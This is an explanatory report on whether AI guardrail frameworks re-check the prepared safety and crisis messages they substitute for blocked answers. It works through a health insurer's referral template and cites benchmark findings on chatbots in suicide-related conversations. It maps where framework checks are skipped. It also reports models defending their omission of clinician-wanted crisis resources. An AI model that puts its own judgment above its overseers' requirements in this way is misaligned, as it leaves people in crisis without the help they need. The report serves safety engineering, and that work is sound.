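# Should Guardrails Check the Safety Messages That Other Guardrails Send?

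## What happens when a guardrail replaces an answer with a prepared message?

Large language models write the replies in chatbots, customer service assistants and other products. The companies that operate these products often add guardrails, which are checks that can pass, change or block the model's inputs or outputs. A guardrail may be a list of forbidden words, a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories such as self-harm or financial advice), or a second language model that applies a policy.

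When a guardrail blocks a request, the software usually sends a replacement message, which the operator has prepared, instead of the model's answer. This may be a plain refusal or an escalation, which directs the user to human help. Much the same software handles both. A customer who asks a bank's assistant for stock tips and gets a clumsy refusal loses very little, but someone who has just written about suicide may act on the message they receive, and a wrong telephone number in it can do real harm.

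### Where the replacement enters

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a guardrail service that is a good example of how such services work. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the service first checks the user's input against every policy the operator has configured, running the checks in parallel to save time. If the input violates a policy, the service returns a message the operator wrote in advance and discards the model's work. If the input passes, the service checks the model's answer. If the answer violates a policy, the service either replaces all of it with another prepared message or masks only the sensitive part, for instance by replacing an email address with the tag {EMAIL}. If the answer passes, the service returns it unchanged. AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* adds a "detect" setting, in which the guardrail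 records what it found but takes no action.

Other software has more stages. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Sequence Diagrams*, which document the company's NeMo Guardrails toolkit, show further checks on the documents the system retrieves and the tools it runs. The input and output checks can each allow, alter or reject a text. Operators can also stack several guardrails. In LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models, stacked guardrails run in the order the developer lists them. In this report, the upstream check is the guardrail that fires first and causes the replacement. A downstream check is any guardrail that could run after the replacement.

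The replacement message can enter before the user could have seen any answer from the model, or after the model has written an answer that the software then withholds. In some products, the message comes from outside the guardrail. Flowable's *Adding Guardrails to an Agent* describes business-process software in which a triggered guardrail only sets a flag. The step finishes normally with no text in it, and the surrounding process has to check the flag and supply a fallback. Streaming complicates the second case because the user sees the answer piece by piece. In Redpanda's *Agentic Data Plane*, the software holds each batch of text until the guardrail allows it. If the guardrail blocks a batch, the prepared message replaces that batch and the stream ends, but the user keeps whatever arrived earlier and may see part of an answer followed by a refusal.

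### Four kinds of replacement message

The simplest prepared message is a refusal worded the same way every time. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, collects responses from leading chatbots to queries about suicide and self-harm. One two-sentence response contained a refusal to help with material related to self-harm and a link to an international suicide prevention association.

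A template is a stored message with gaps, called fields, that software fills in when it sends the message. The operator controls all the other words. In an example from Rasa, which makes software for conversational assistants, the confirmation of a card replacement always has the same wording except for the delivery method, which comes from the assistant's memory of the conversation. Rasa's *responses.yml* recommends such templates for legal disclosures, compliance notices and regulated confirmations.

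In the third kind, a language model writes the message or rewrites a stored one. Rasa's *Contextual Response Rephraser* gives a model the stored text and a summary or transcript of the conversation, and the model rewrites the text to fit the context. This can spare users from getting the same stiff sentence twice in a row, but the operator no longer knows exactly what they will read. Rasa warns that the model sometimes changes the meaning slightly, and that a lower "temperature" (the setting that governs how varied a model's wording is) makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

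The fourth kind of prepared message goes to someone other than the user. In May 2026 OpenAI began letting adult ChatGPT users nominate a friend, relative or caregiver whom the company may alert. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), automated monitoring first flags a conversation that suggests a serious risk of self-harm. ChatGPT then tells the user that an alert may follow and encourages them to get in touch with the contact themselves. A small team of trained people reviews the case, which OpenAI aims to do in under an hour. If they consider the concern serious, the contact receives a short notification by email, text message or in the app. It gives the general reason but leaves out the conversation. The alert accompanies the reply to the user and does not replace it, but it belongs here because it is also prepared text sent in response to a trigger, and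 because its reader has not seen the conversation and cannot easily tell if something in the message is wrong.

### An insurer's assistant, step by step

Suppose that a health insurer runs one assistant for its members in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. For conversations that its guardrails block, it has written this template:

> I can't help with {topic}. If you are in danger, call {emergency_number}. You can talk to {helpline_name} on {helpline_number}. {handoff_line}

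The words in braces are the fields. The first sentence is a refusal, and the middle two escalate to outside services. The last field holds a sentence offering help from the insurer's own staff, such as "A nurse from our care team can call you today."

A member in Ohio asks whether her plan covers therapy, then asks how much of her medication would be fatal. A guardrail blocks the second question. If all goes well, she gets a prepared message saying that the assistant can't help with questions about overdose, that she should call 911 if she is in danger, that she can call 988 to talk to the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, and that a nurse can call her. A member in Leeds should get the same message with 999 and a British helpline, and a member in Perth should get it with 000 and an Australian helpline.

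Every step from the trigger to the message the member receives belongs to the safety path. In the insurer's case there are six:

1. Detect. The upstream check fires on the member's request or on the model's answer, and attaches a category such as self-harm.
2. Choose the template. The software looks up which stored message goes with that category. An insurer would probably have several, since a request for a diagnosis calls for different wording from a crisis.
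3. Choose the locale, which is the combination of country and language for which a message is written. The software might take it from the member's policy, the settings of the phone or the language of the conversation, and these can disagree.
4. Fill the fields. The emergency number and the helpline come from a table with a row for each locale, the handoff line perhaps from a staffing schedule, and the topic from the guardrail's category or from the member's own words.
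5. Render. The software turns the completed text into whatever the channel can carry: a chat message with a number to tap, a plain text message, a synthetic voice on a telephone line.
6. Deliver. The message leaves the insurer's systems and appears in front of the member.

Real products do not always separate these steps. Rasa, for example, lets an operator store several variants of a message and picks among them based on the channel and facts it has recorded about the conversation, so a single lookup can choose both the template and the locale. A fixed refusal has no fields to fill. For OpenAI's alert, a person decides between detection and delivery whether the conversation is serious enough to justify sending one.

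### Why operators use prepared text at all

A modern model could write all of this itself, probably in a kinder tone. Some operators still use stored wording because the exact words matter. Rasa's *Responses* lists a recording notice at the start of a call, a fraud warning when a customer reports a stolen card, and a legal disclaimer after a transaction. Rasa advises against storing everything this way because the result sounds like a scripted phone menu.

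Operators now also have a legal reason to use prepared messages. *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025), a statute in ETO AGORA's database of AI legislation, bars an operator from running a companion chatbot without a protocol on suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal thoughts. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* counts twelve American states with companion chatbot laws by the middle of 2026. The California law does not require stored wording, but a stored notification is the easiest kind to show to a regulator. The insurer may well fall outside the law, which excludes many customer service tools, according to the law firm Perkins Coie's *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*.

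The third reason is reliability, and the best evidence comes from the data company Scale AI. In October 2026, *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 frontier models on 718 simulated conversations in which a user shows signs of suicidal distress or self-harm. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side. Each conversation has its own criteria for a good reply, about ten on average. A model drafted these from the clinicians' notes, and the clinicians then heavily rewrote them. The criteria cover seven aspects of crisis support, including identifying the distress, calming the situation and pointing to resources. Every model answered every conversation three times, and a panel of three language models marked each criterion as met or missed in the final reply.

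What matters most here is a conditional probability that Rein and colleagues call the recognition-action gap:

> Pr(the reply misses at least one resources criterion | the reply meets every identification criterion)

Models sometimes recognised a crisis but left out something the clinician wanted the user to be pointed to. They met every identification criterion in 36,337 scored conversations, and missed a resources criterion in 12,824 of those (35.3%). The rate ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst. The automated judges do not seem to have produced the gap, because on a calibration set that clinicians also marked, the rate was 38.0% using the clinicians' labels and 38.6% using the automated judges'.

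A reply can give a helpline and still fail a resources criterion, because the criterion can be quite specific, such as a particular crisis service or a safety step that suits the situation. The figure above therefore doesn't measure how often chatbots give no referral, though *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported the study for *Time* under a summary line that they "frequently fail to refer users to resources." Rein and colleagues read 200 randomly chosen conversations from the gap to check for referrals. In 94.5% of them the model offered some route to human help at some point, and in the other 5.5% it never did. The final reply offered none in 18%. If the sample is representative, the final reply had no referral of any kind in roughly 6% of the conversations that the models recognised as a crisis, and about 2% had none from start to finish.

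These numbers are still a concern for an insurer with many members, and a template does address them. Once it fires, the message includes the emergency number and the helpline, whatever the model would have written. It also helps when the model offers a route earlier in a conversation but omits it from the last reply, which happened in 21% of the multi-turn conversations in the sample. A template does much less for the rest of the gap, where the usual fault was incomplete or generic guidance, because a standing referral to a national helpline is itself very generic.

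Another of the study's experiments strengthens the case for stored wording. Rein and colleagues showed models one of their own replies that failed a criterion, next to a reply that met it. In 85% of cases, weighted by the importance clinicians assigned, the model could tell which reply met the criterion after reading the criterion, but did not consider that reply the better message. When the missing item was a resource, the models explicitly defended leaving it out in 39.4% of their explanations. The experiment cannot settle whether the models or the clinicians are right, which is a clinical question. But an operator who sides with the clinicians has grounds for writing the referral rather than leaving it to the model.

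The benchmark also recorded cases in which a filter fired and no replacement message followed. One model, Claude Fable 5, returned an empty final reply in 7.5% of attempts, which is worse than even a fixed refusal with a telephone number. The empty replies came back quickly, carried a content-filter flag and, in 46 conversations, recurred at the same points in all three runs, which suggests a fixed filter in front of the model. Rein and colleagues could not tell whether the filter belonged to the model's provider or to the service they used to reach it. It blanked 34.2% of attempts in conversations of escalating agitation and 0.8% of those about planning a suicide.

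DistressBench has limits that matter for the insurer. Its conversations are in English, its resource criteria assume American services, and it tested models with an ordinary assistant's instructions rather than finished products with their banners and templates. A larger evaluation by Transluce, a research organisation, covers some of what it leaves out. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model variants and reported in August 2026 that recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and that they connected users to human support far more often than their predecessors. It also compared consumer apps with the bare models that developers use, and found that the apps were not generally safer apart from their resource banners. So the prepared text is the main thing the surrounding product adds.

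Clinicians object to relying too heavily on prepared messages. Saltz and Leibowicz point out that telling someone to call 988 is not a safety plan, which is a document that a clinician and a patient work out together, and that a system that ends the conversation and displays a number may be giving inadequate support. They argue that how a referral is made matters as much as the referral itself. This is a reason to write better replacement messages and, in some cases, to let the model continue the conversation. It also makes the content of the message more important, since a user whose conversation has just ended has little else to go on.

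### What no check has looked at yet

When the guardrail fired on the member in Ohio, it evaluated her question. If it had fired a moment later, it would have evaluated the model's answer. Either way, the insurer has set aside the text that the guardrail evaluated and is sending her a different message, which no guardrail has evaluated. A clinician and a lawyer may have approved the template for that message, but it had four or five blanks, and they could not know which row of the table the software would use to fill them that evening.

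The question is whether any downstream check should run on the replacement message before she receives it, and if so, which one. We assume here that the upstream check was right to fire, since blocking harmless requests is a separate fault with its own remedy. The answer may differ among the four kinds of message, because somebody read the text of a fixed refusal before release, while a rephrased refusal has only just been generated. A downstream check is also a guardrail, with the same power to change or block, so if it is wrong about a correct message, the member in Ohio may never see the number.

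## Do today's guardrail frameworks check their own replacement messages?

Some frameworks run later checks on a replacement message and others skip them. This usually depends on where the message enters the software, and a developer can change the outcome without noticing, for example by reordering a list. LangChain is a good example because it publishes the complete code for a small stack of guardrails, so readers can follow a blocked request from start to finish.

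### A blocked request in LangChain

LangChain runs a developer's guardrails at fixed points called hooks. The `before_agent` hook runs once when a request arrives, and `after_agent` runs once at the end. The `before_model` and `after_model` hooks run before and after every call to the model. One request can involve several calls, because the model can use a tool and then continue.

The example in LangChain's *Guardrails* has four layers:

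1. A keyword filter runs in `before_agent` and looks for words such as "hack" and "exploit".
2. A redaction step removes email addresses from the user's input and from the model's output.
3. An approval step pauses the agent so that a person can decide whether it may send an email.
4. A safety check runs in `after_agent`. It passes the final response to a small language model, which has to answer SAFE or UNSAFE.

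Suppose a user asks how to hack into a database. The filter finds "hack", adds the message "I cannot process requests containing inappropriate content. Please rephrase your request." and jumps to "end". According to LangChain's *Custom middleware*, "end" means the first `after_agent` hook if the developer has installed one. The software therefore skips the model and the hooks around it, including the redaction, and there is no email to approve. The safety check still runs, and it evaluates the filter's refusal.

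If the small model outputs UNSAFE, the code overwrites the refusal with "I cannot provide that response. Please rephrase your request." So the stack checks the filter's replacement message but not the safety check's own.

The check on the filter's message is also weak. The small model gets the response without the user's question, so it could catch an offensive sentence but not a refusal sent to someone who needed a helpline. The filter always sends the same sentence, so a person could approve it once, but the operator instead pays for a model to check it every time the filter blocks something.

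Streaming may give the redaction layer another way to reach the refusal. From version 1.3.2, LangChain also applies output redaction to streamed content, including snapshots of the agent's state, which contain the refusal. An insurer whose referral includes a crisis service's email address should test before release whether the address gets redacted.

The health insurer could adapt the stack by replacing the banned words with phrases about suicide and the refusal with its own template. The safety check would then have more to check, since the template's fields vary, but asking whether a text is "safe and appropriate" won't distinguish a correct telephone number from a wrong one. If the small model misjudged the referral, the member would be told to rephrase her request and would get no number. The insurer would also have to rewrite the filter, which checks only the first message it receives.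 When LangChain stores the conversation history, that is the opening message, so the filter would miss the member in Ohio, who began by asking about therapy.

### Why the order of the list matters

LangChain runs stacked guardrails' hooks in list order before the model and in reverse order after it, from the last item to the first. Its description of stacked guardrails as ones that "execute in order" is true only of the hooks that run before the model.

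Suppose the insurer adds a check that compares every telephone number in the final message with an approved list, and makes it an `after_agent` hook like the safety check. If the number check comes first in the middleware list, it runs last and covers anything the safety check has written. If the same two checks are listed in the opposite order, the number check runs first, and the safety check can then overwrite an approved referral with text that no other check evaluates. LangChain advises developers to put critical middleware first in the list, where it processes the request first and the reply last.

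How a guardrail replaces a message also affects whether the replacement gets checked. One of LangChain's sample `after_model` hooks looks for the word "BLOCKED" in the model's response. If it finds the word, it adds a refusal and jumps to "end", so any `after_model` hooks that have not run yet never check the refusal.

NVIDIA offers an add-on that runs its NeMo Guardrails checks inside LangChain's hooks. Which checks run on the add-on's replacement message depends on whether it blocked an answer or a request. According to NVIDIA's *Agent Middleware*, when an output check blocks an answer, the add-on replaces the answer with a policy message and lets the agent finish normally. It doesn't jump, so the remaining `after_model` hooks should still run on the new text. When an input check blocks a request, the add-on jumps to "end", and its own output checks never run on the message it sends. LangChain's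 `after_agent` hooks run in both cases.

The add-on accepts one text for blocked inputs and one for blocked outputs. The default texts give "content policy" as the reason and offer no help. The insurer needs more than one template, so this would not be enough. It could instead set the add-on to raise an exception, an error that includes the name of the check that fired. The insurer's code would have to catch the exception and could then pick the right template. But an exception stops the agent, so none of LangChain's remaining hooks would run on the message.

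### Does NeMo Guardrails check its own refusals?

NeMo Guardrails also works without LangChain. Its input rails check the user's message, its dialog rails steer the conversation when a message matches a pattern the developer has described, and its output rails check the reply. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* gives a general rule that output rails process a message after the dialog rails have generated it. Read literally, the rule covers stored messages as well as generated ones.

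NVIDIA's worked examples suggest that at least the messages rails send when they block something are not checked. NVIDIA's *Output Variables* uses a demonstration bot for a company's employees, with an input rail and an output rail that each ask a language model whether a text breaks company policy. A user asks a harmless question, who the company's president is and when they were born, and the input rail blocks it. The log shows that the input rail took 0.77 seconds, nearly all of it in a single language model call, and that the software then fetched the stored sentence "I'm sorry, I can't respond to that" in about half a millisecond and stopped. The log lists no output rail among those that ran, gives "None" for the output rails' duration and records one model call in total.

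In an even clearer example from NVIDIA's *Output Rails*, the developer adds an output rail that blocks any answer containing the word "proprietary" and replaces it with "I cannot talk about proprietary technology." This message contains the banned word, so if the rail ran on its own message, it would keep blocking and resending it. Instead, the user receives the message. The general output check, which runs on a language model, appears only once in the record of calls, for the model's original answer.

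This also shows why a toolkit might exempt stored messages on purpose, since a rule written for a model's answers can easily block the text that explains the rule. NVIDIA's sample policy for the output check includes one line about refusals, that they should be polite, but in these examples it can only affect refusals the model writes.

In the examples, no output rail runs on the messages that input and output rails send. The examples don't prove that current versions work the same way, because the log dates from February 2024 and the toolkit has changed since. Version 0.24.0, for example, added a new way for rails to report whether they allow, block or alter a text, according to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*.

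The examples also don't show whether output rails run on stored messages from dialog rails, which is the most important case for the insurer. NVIDIA's general rule implies that they would. The demonstration bot uses dialog rails to handle questions about self-harm, with "What are ways to hurt myself?" as a sample question. An operator can check its own version by sending such a question with logging switched on and looking for the output rails in the log.

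NeMo Guardrails can also generate a refusal instead of using stored text. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* explains how a developer can replace the default refusal with their own. But according to NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide*, the system usually produces a message by looking up similar examples and having a language model write a new one. If a developer refers to a self-harm message in the configuration but forgets to define its text, a model may write the message instead.

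### Blocks that switch off later checks

AWS does not describe any step in which Amazon Bedrock Guardrails evaluates the prepared message it sends after a block. The billing rules are consistent with there being no such step. AWS charges for evaluating the input if the guardrail blocks the input, and for evaluating both the input and the model's response if it blocks the response, but lists no charge for evaluating the prepared message. Leaving the message unchecked seems reasonable when it is fixed text that the operator entered in the configuration, although nothing in the service would then catch a mistake in it.

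Google's Agent Development Kit has callbacks, which are functions that run at fixed points. They have nearly the same names as LangChain's hooks but behave differently. According to Google's *Types of Callbacks*, if the `before_agent` callback returns a message, the kit sends it and skips both the agent and the `after_agent` callback. LangChain still runs its `after_agent` hook in that situation. If the insurer moved its assistant from LangChain to Google's kit and kept every check under its old name, it would lose the final check on requests blocked at this point, and no error would alert anyone.

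One step later, if the `before_model` callback blocks a request by returning a message, the kit skips the model and treats the message as the model's response. The agent itself has run, so the `after_agent` callback should follow, though it is less clear whether `after_model` does. But `after_agent` cannot replace the message, because the kit sends whatever it returns as an addition to the original. If the insurer's number check found a wrong crisis line at this point, it could only send the right one underneath, and the member would have to work out which to call. Google Cloud offers a hosted version of these callbacks in which `after_agent` can replace the output, so the same check could correct the number there.

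In Python, a developer can also attach several functions to one callback. Google's framework runs them in order and stops at the first one that returns a result. If the first of three output checks replaces the model's answer, the other two never run on the replacement. In LangChain, by contrast, the remaining hooks still run unless one of them jumps.

Voice products need separate attention because callbacks in Google's live sessions run at different points in the conversation than in chat, and a block has different effects. In the Go-language version of the kit, model callbacks do not run in live sessions at all. If the insurer reused its chat guardrails on a telephone line, the upstream check might never run.

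### Checking a repaired answer again

The library from the company Guardrails AI comes closest to a deliberate second check. It tests a model's output with functions called validators, and the developer chooses what happens when the output fails. Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* lists seven options. For example, the software can record the failure and do nothing else, ask the model for a new answer, return nothing, or repair the text with ordinary code that, for instance, deletes sentences a validator flags as made up.

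With the FIX_REASK option, the software repairs the text, validates the repaired version, and asks the model for a new answer if that version also fails. It is the only one of the seven options that Guardrails AI describes as validating text that the software has altered.

FIX_REASK is useful for an answer that needs a small correction, but less suited to a crisis referral. Rerunning a validator detects only the kind of fault it was built to find, so a repaired answer can pass a check for offensive language and still contain a wrong number. If the repair fails, FIX_REASK asks the model for new wording, which an operator who uses templates is trying to avoid. It also does not work with streaming.

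For complex products, Guardrails AI recommends raising an exception and handling it in the developer's own code. The insurer then controls its message, but the library does not validate it unless the insurer adds a step to do so.

### When the interface sends a signal instead of a message

The Claude API, which gives developers direct access to Anthropic's models, has no replacement message. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that when a safety classifier on one of the recent models declines a request, the developer's software receives an ordinary successful response with the `stop_reason` field set to "refusal". If the classifier fires before the model has written anything, the response has no content. If it fires partway through, the response may contain a partial answer, which Anthropic tells developers to discard.

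The developer has to write the message the user sees. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* recommends "user-friendly messages" but supplies no wording. The developer also decides whether to run any check on these messages.

Software that displays the content without checking `stop_reason` will show the user a blank message. This may explain some of the empty replies in DistressBench.

Only some refusals carry the signal. The operator's output checks run on a refusal written by the model, as on any other answer, but they have no text to evaluate if a classifier blocks the request before the model has written anything.

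The insurer also cannot choose its crisis template from the API's response alone. Anthropic lists five categories of refusal, which cover cyberattacks, biological harm, the development of competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and everything else in the usage policy. None is specific to self-harm, and the category can be empty, so the insurer needs its own classifier for the member's message. A refusal may come with a short explanation that the developer can display, but Anthropic warns that its wording can change, so nobody at the insurer could approve it in advance.

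#### What happens after a refusal

Anthropic tells developers to reset the conversation after a refusal, because the API will otherwise keep refusing. They can remove or rephrase the message that caused the refusal, or clear the history. The sample code clears all of it, which could be harmful in a crisis. If the member in Ohio replied to the referral with "I don't want to call anyone", the model would receive that as the first message of a new conversation, with no sign that she had asked about an overdose.

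The alternative is a fallback model, which answers the request that the first model's classifier declined. In the simplest setting, the API picks the model Anthropic recommends for that category of refusal. Developers can also name up to three models, which the API tries in order. The response identifies the model that answered, and later messages in the conversation normally go straight to that model for about an hour. On a streaming request, the fallback model continues from the text the user has already seen, so one reply can come from two models.

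A fallback model makes refusals rarer, but the operator still needs a replacement message. Some categories have no recommended fallback, and every model on the list may decline. If a fallback model is overloaded, the API returns the earlier refusal. Anthropic also warns that the fallback setting does not carry over to model calls made inside a tool, and that code that retries failed requests needs its own fallback setting.

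A fallback model's answer is newly generated text, so it should go through the same output checks as any other answer. For most refusals, using a fallback model is a good choice because the user gets help instead of an apology. The choice is less clear in a crisis. The recognition-action gap in DistressBench is a reason to send the template instead, at least until the insurer has tested how the fallback model handles such conversations. The insurer would again need its own classifier to treat a crisis differently from other refusals.

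### When one product runs inside another

Many operators combine several of these products, and a combination can behave differently from its parts. Suppose the insurer builds its assistant in LangChain and uses a model behind an Amazon Bedrock guardrail. When the guardrail blocks a request, LangChain would receive the prepared message in place of the model's answer, and would normally run its `after_model` and `after_agent` hooks on it. LangChain would then check a message that Bedrock had not, even if no one at the insurer planned it.

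NVIDIA warns that some of its output checks may wrongly flag an empty message when the model calls a tool and writes no text. An empty refusal from the Claude API might trigger the same fault. The check would then block the empty message and send its default notice about content policy, which is better than a blank screen but would still not give the member a number to call.

The table shows what each product does when its check blocks something. With every product, operators can still add their own check just before the message reaches the user.

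| Product | What happens on a block | Do later checks run on the message? | Who writes the text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain, keyword filter in the example | Adds a refusal and jumps to "end" | `after_agent` hooks do; `after_model` hooks do not | Developer |
| LangChain, safety check in the example | Overwrites the final message | Only `after_agent` hooks earlier in the list; the example has none | Developer |
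| NVIDIA's add-on for LangChain, blocked input | Skips the model and jumps to "end" | Its own output checks do not; `after_agent` hooks do | NVIDIA by default, or developer |
| NVIDIA's add-on for LangChain, blocked output | Replaces the answer | `after_model` hooks earlier in the list and `after_agent` hooks should | NVIDIA by default, or developer |
| NeMo Guardrails | Sends a refusal and stops | Not in NVIDIA's examples of input and output rails; unsettled for stored dialog messages | NVIDIA by default, developer, or a model if no text is stored |
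| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Returns a prepared message and discards the model's work | AWS describes no such check | Operator |
| Google's kit, block in `before_agent` | Skips the agent | `after_agent` does not | Developer |
| Google's kit, block in `before_model` | Skips the model | `after_agent` should, but can only add to the message; unclear for `after_model` | Developer |
| Guardrails AI, FIX_REASK | Repairs the answer, or asks for a new one | Validation runs again on the repaired text | Software, then the model if the repair fails |
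| Claude API | Returns a refusal signal, or a fallback model's answer | Only checks that the developer adds | Developer, or the fallback model |

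## What can be wrong with the text of a safety message?

Here we assume that the guardrail was right to fire and look at how its replacement message can go wrong. The check an operator is most likely to have already is a general harmful-content classifier, which looks for hate, violence, sexual content, encouragement of self-harm and similar material. It would pass nearly all faulty safety messages, because most of them contain factual errors but have a harmless tone.

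For comparison, this is what the member in Ohio should receive:

> I can't help with questions about overdose. If you are in danger, call 911. You can talk to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline on 988. A nurse from our care team can call you today.

### Empty and unfilled fields

Suppose the software can't find the table row for her locale. What she receives depends on how the code treats a missing value. Some code leaves the name of the field in place:

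> I can't help with questions about overdose. If you are in danger, call {emergency_number}. You can talk to {helpline_name} on {helpline_number}.

Other code inserts nothing:

> I can't help with questions about overdose. If you are in danger, call . You can talk to on .

The first version is ugly but easy to catch, because a simple search finds the braces. The second has only odd spacing to search for, and a synthetic voice on a telephone line would read past the gaps. An empty field at the end of the message is harder still to catch. If the staffing schedule fails to load and the handoff line is blank, the member gets a message that reads well but doesn't mention the nurse. Nobody could find that fault from the text alone, because the same message is correct at night, when no nurse is on duty.

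In January 2024, some Amazon listings, apparently written with ChatGPT, contained unfilled fields. Tangermann, in *Amazon Is Selling Products With AI-Generated Names*, found a set of six outdoor chairs whose description still had the word "product" and three numbered tasks in square brackets. The AI Incident Database includes a product title containing a language model's apology that it "cannot complete this task without the initial input". The seller had probably sent the model a request with the details missing, then published the reply as the product's name.

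That title is a warning to operators who let a model write or rephrase their safety messages. An empty field in a plain template leaves a gap, but a model may write a fluent sentence around it. It might ask the member which helpline she means, or supply a number from its training data that could be out of date.

None of these messages contains anything for a harmful-content classifier to flag. A language model asked to judge whether a text is "safe and appropriate", as in LangChain's example, might flag the braces, but nothing in the text would lead it to flag the missing nurse.

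### The wrong template for the event

The member's question could match two of the insurer's categories, medical advice and self-harm. If the software uses whichever category arrives first, she might receive this:

> I can't give advice about doses. Please ask your doctor or pharmacist at your next appointment.

This would be a good reply to someone who had asked whether to take a tablet with food. A harmful-content classifier would pass it because the words are harmless. Giving the classifier her question too might not help, because it would still check for a dangerous answer, not a missing helpline. The insurer could compare the upstream check's category with the template's category. That would catch a faulty lookup, but not a case where the upstream check had chosen the wrong category.

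An operator can also use one template for too many events. In *What Do AI Chatbots Have to Say for Themselves?*, Hepburn tested four chatbots and found that Character.AI stopped the conversation and showed a "help is available" pop-up for words about either suicide or eating disorders. After explicit suicidal language, the pop-up led to a support AI and a way to find a helpline through an international suicide prevention association. If users who mention an eating disorder get the same two resources, neither is specific to their problem. Even for a suicidal user, the first resource offered was another AI, and reaching either one took several clicks.

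#### Refusals with the wrong explanation

Refusals can also give the wrong reason or name the wrong company. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes several such faults. A harness is the program around a language model that sends it requests, carries out the actions specified in its output and shows the user what happened. Joshi built a harness called Crewroom, a private desktop application that works with several families of models, and tested ten other harnesses by hand.

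One fault on Joshi's list is a refusal that links to another vendor's policy. This could easily happen in software that switches between models, if the operator writes a refusal for one company's model and the software reuses it when another company's model declines. Joshi's solution is to show a policy link only for the model family that the policy covers. In the insurer's case, the faulty message might look like this:

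> Our AI provider's usage policy does not allow this request. Read the policy here.

If the message links to the wrong company's policy, a member who wanted stock tips loses a minute. The mistake is more serious for a member in crisis, who needed a telephone number and got the wrong policy instead.

Joshi found a worse fault by running Crewroom against a scripted stand-in for a model provider. The stand-in returned a refusal in a field reserved for refusals. Crewroom announced an empty response and asked again, so the user never learned that the model had refused. With the same fault, the insurer's assistant might show the member this:

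> The assistant returned an empty reply. Trying again.

A similar mistake is possible with the Claude API because its refusals can arrive without text. The retries also take time, since Crewroom asks again up to twice after an empty reply and, for most model families, waits five seconds before the first retry and ten before the second. Even if the operator ran a harmful-content classifier on status notices, it would again flag nothing.

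Joshi assessed Crewroom alone, against a self-written checklist, and ran most scenarios only once, so the result shows that this fault occurs in working software but not how common it is. Joshi's rules for handling refusals require the notice to give the true reason, which Crewroom's did not do in this test.

### Facts that have gone out of date

A template that was correct when a clinician approved it can be wrong a year later. The best-documented example is the telephone number of the American suicide prevention line, which was 1-800-273-8255 until 988 came into use in July 2022.

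In a study published in 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, put 30 questions about suicide to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They asked each chatbot every question 100 times and coded all 9,000 replies. When a chatbot deflected or refused, they noted whether it suggested getting help or gave a hotline number. ChatGPT consistently gave the older number instead of 988, as Petrova (2025) reported in *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. In the insurer's message, the same fault would look like this:

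> You can talk to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline on 1-800-273-8255.

A user who called the old number, as ChatGPT advised, would still have reached the right service. When the number changed, the 988 Lifeline (2022) explained that either number would reach the same services, and a therapist quoted in WTOP's *Reach the Suicide and Crisis Lifeline by Calling 988* (2025) confirmed that this was still true. But Hepburn points out that the long number is harder to remember, which matters in a crisis.

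The study describes models from late 2024, which are now old. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, identify them as ChatGPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But 988 had been running for more than two years by late 2024, so the delay was long even then.

Hepburn found both numbers in one product. ChatGPT's text chat gave 988 immediately, while its voice mode gave the old number, and only after Hepburn asked why it had offered no resources. The insurer could have the same problem if its telephone and chat assistants used separate tables and someone updated only one of them.

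The RAND finding and Hepburn's both concern text that a model wrote, so they don't show how often stored templates are out of date. A stored number is also much easier to correct once somebody notices the error. But the findings suggest caution about using a language model to check the facts in a template, because a judge built on one of those older models might not have flagged the old number.

#### A menu option that disappeared

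Some changes take effect overnight. Suppose the insurer had added a line for younger members:

> You can talk to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline on 988. If you are LGBTQ+ and under 25, press 3 for a specially trained counsellor.

This was correct until July 17, 2025, when the Lifeline ended its separate service for these callers. SAMHSA (2025), the federal agency that funds the Lifeline, said the Lifeline would focus on serving everyone who sought help, including people who had used the option. The text message service ended too, according to *The Trump administration shut down the federal suicide prevention lifeline* (Black, 2026). People had been able to reach it by texting the word PRIDE, so an operator would have had to find and change that instruction as well.

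The sentence may have to change again. CT Mirror (2026) reported in July that the administration was working to restore the option by the end of the year, but that the date was not guaranteed. If the option returned, an insurer that had deleted the sentence in 2025 would need someone to remember that it had existed.

In both cases, a caller can still reach the Lifeline. But a small local helpline may close, and the insurer might reorganise its nurse line without telling whoever maintains the assistant. A current number can also be wrong for the user's country, but that error comes from the choice of locale, not the age of the text.

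Fixed messages without fields go out of date as quickly as templates, even if they were approved before release. Links may last longer because the organisation that runs the page can update it, but they are no use to a member on a telephone line. Galvin reports in *Leading AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, struggle to respond to all queries* that OpenAI responded to the RAND study by saying that ChatGPT shares links to resources such as crisis hotlines.

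A harmful-content classifier cannot distinguish an outdated number from a current one, because neither contains harmful content. To catch an outdated number, the insurer has to compare the message with a list that somebody keeps up to date.

### Promises the system cannot keep

The insurer's handoff line makes a promise about what its staff will do. Suppose the member writes at two in the morning and receives this:

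> Stay where you are. I'm passing you to a nurse from our care team now.

Promising a call from a nurse when no nurse is on duty is more dangerous than promising nothing, because the user may wait for the call instead of dialling 988.

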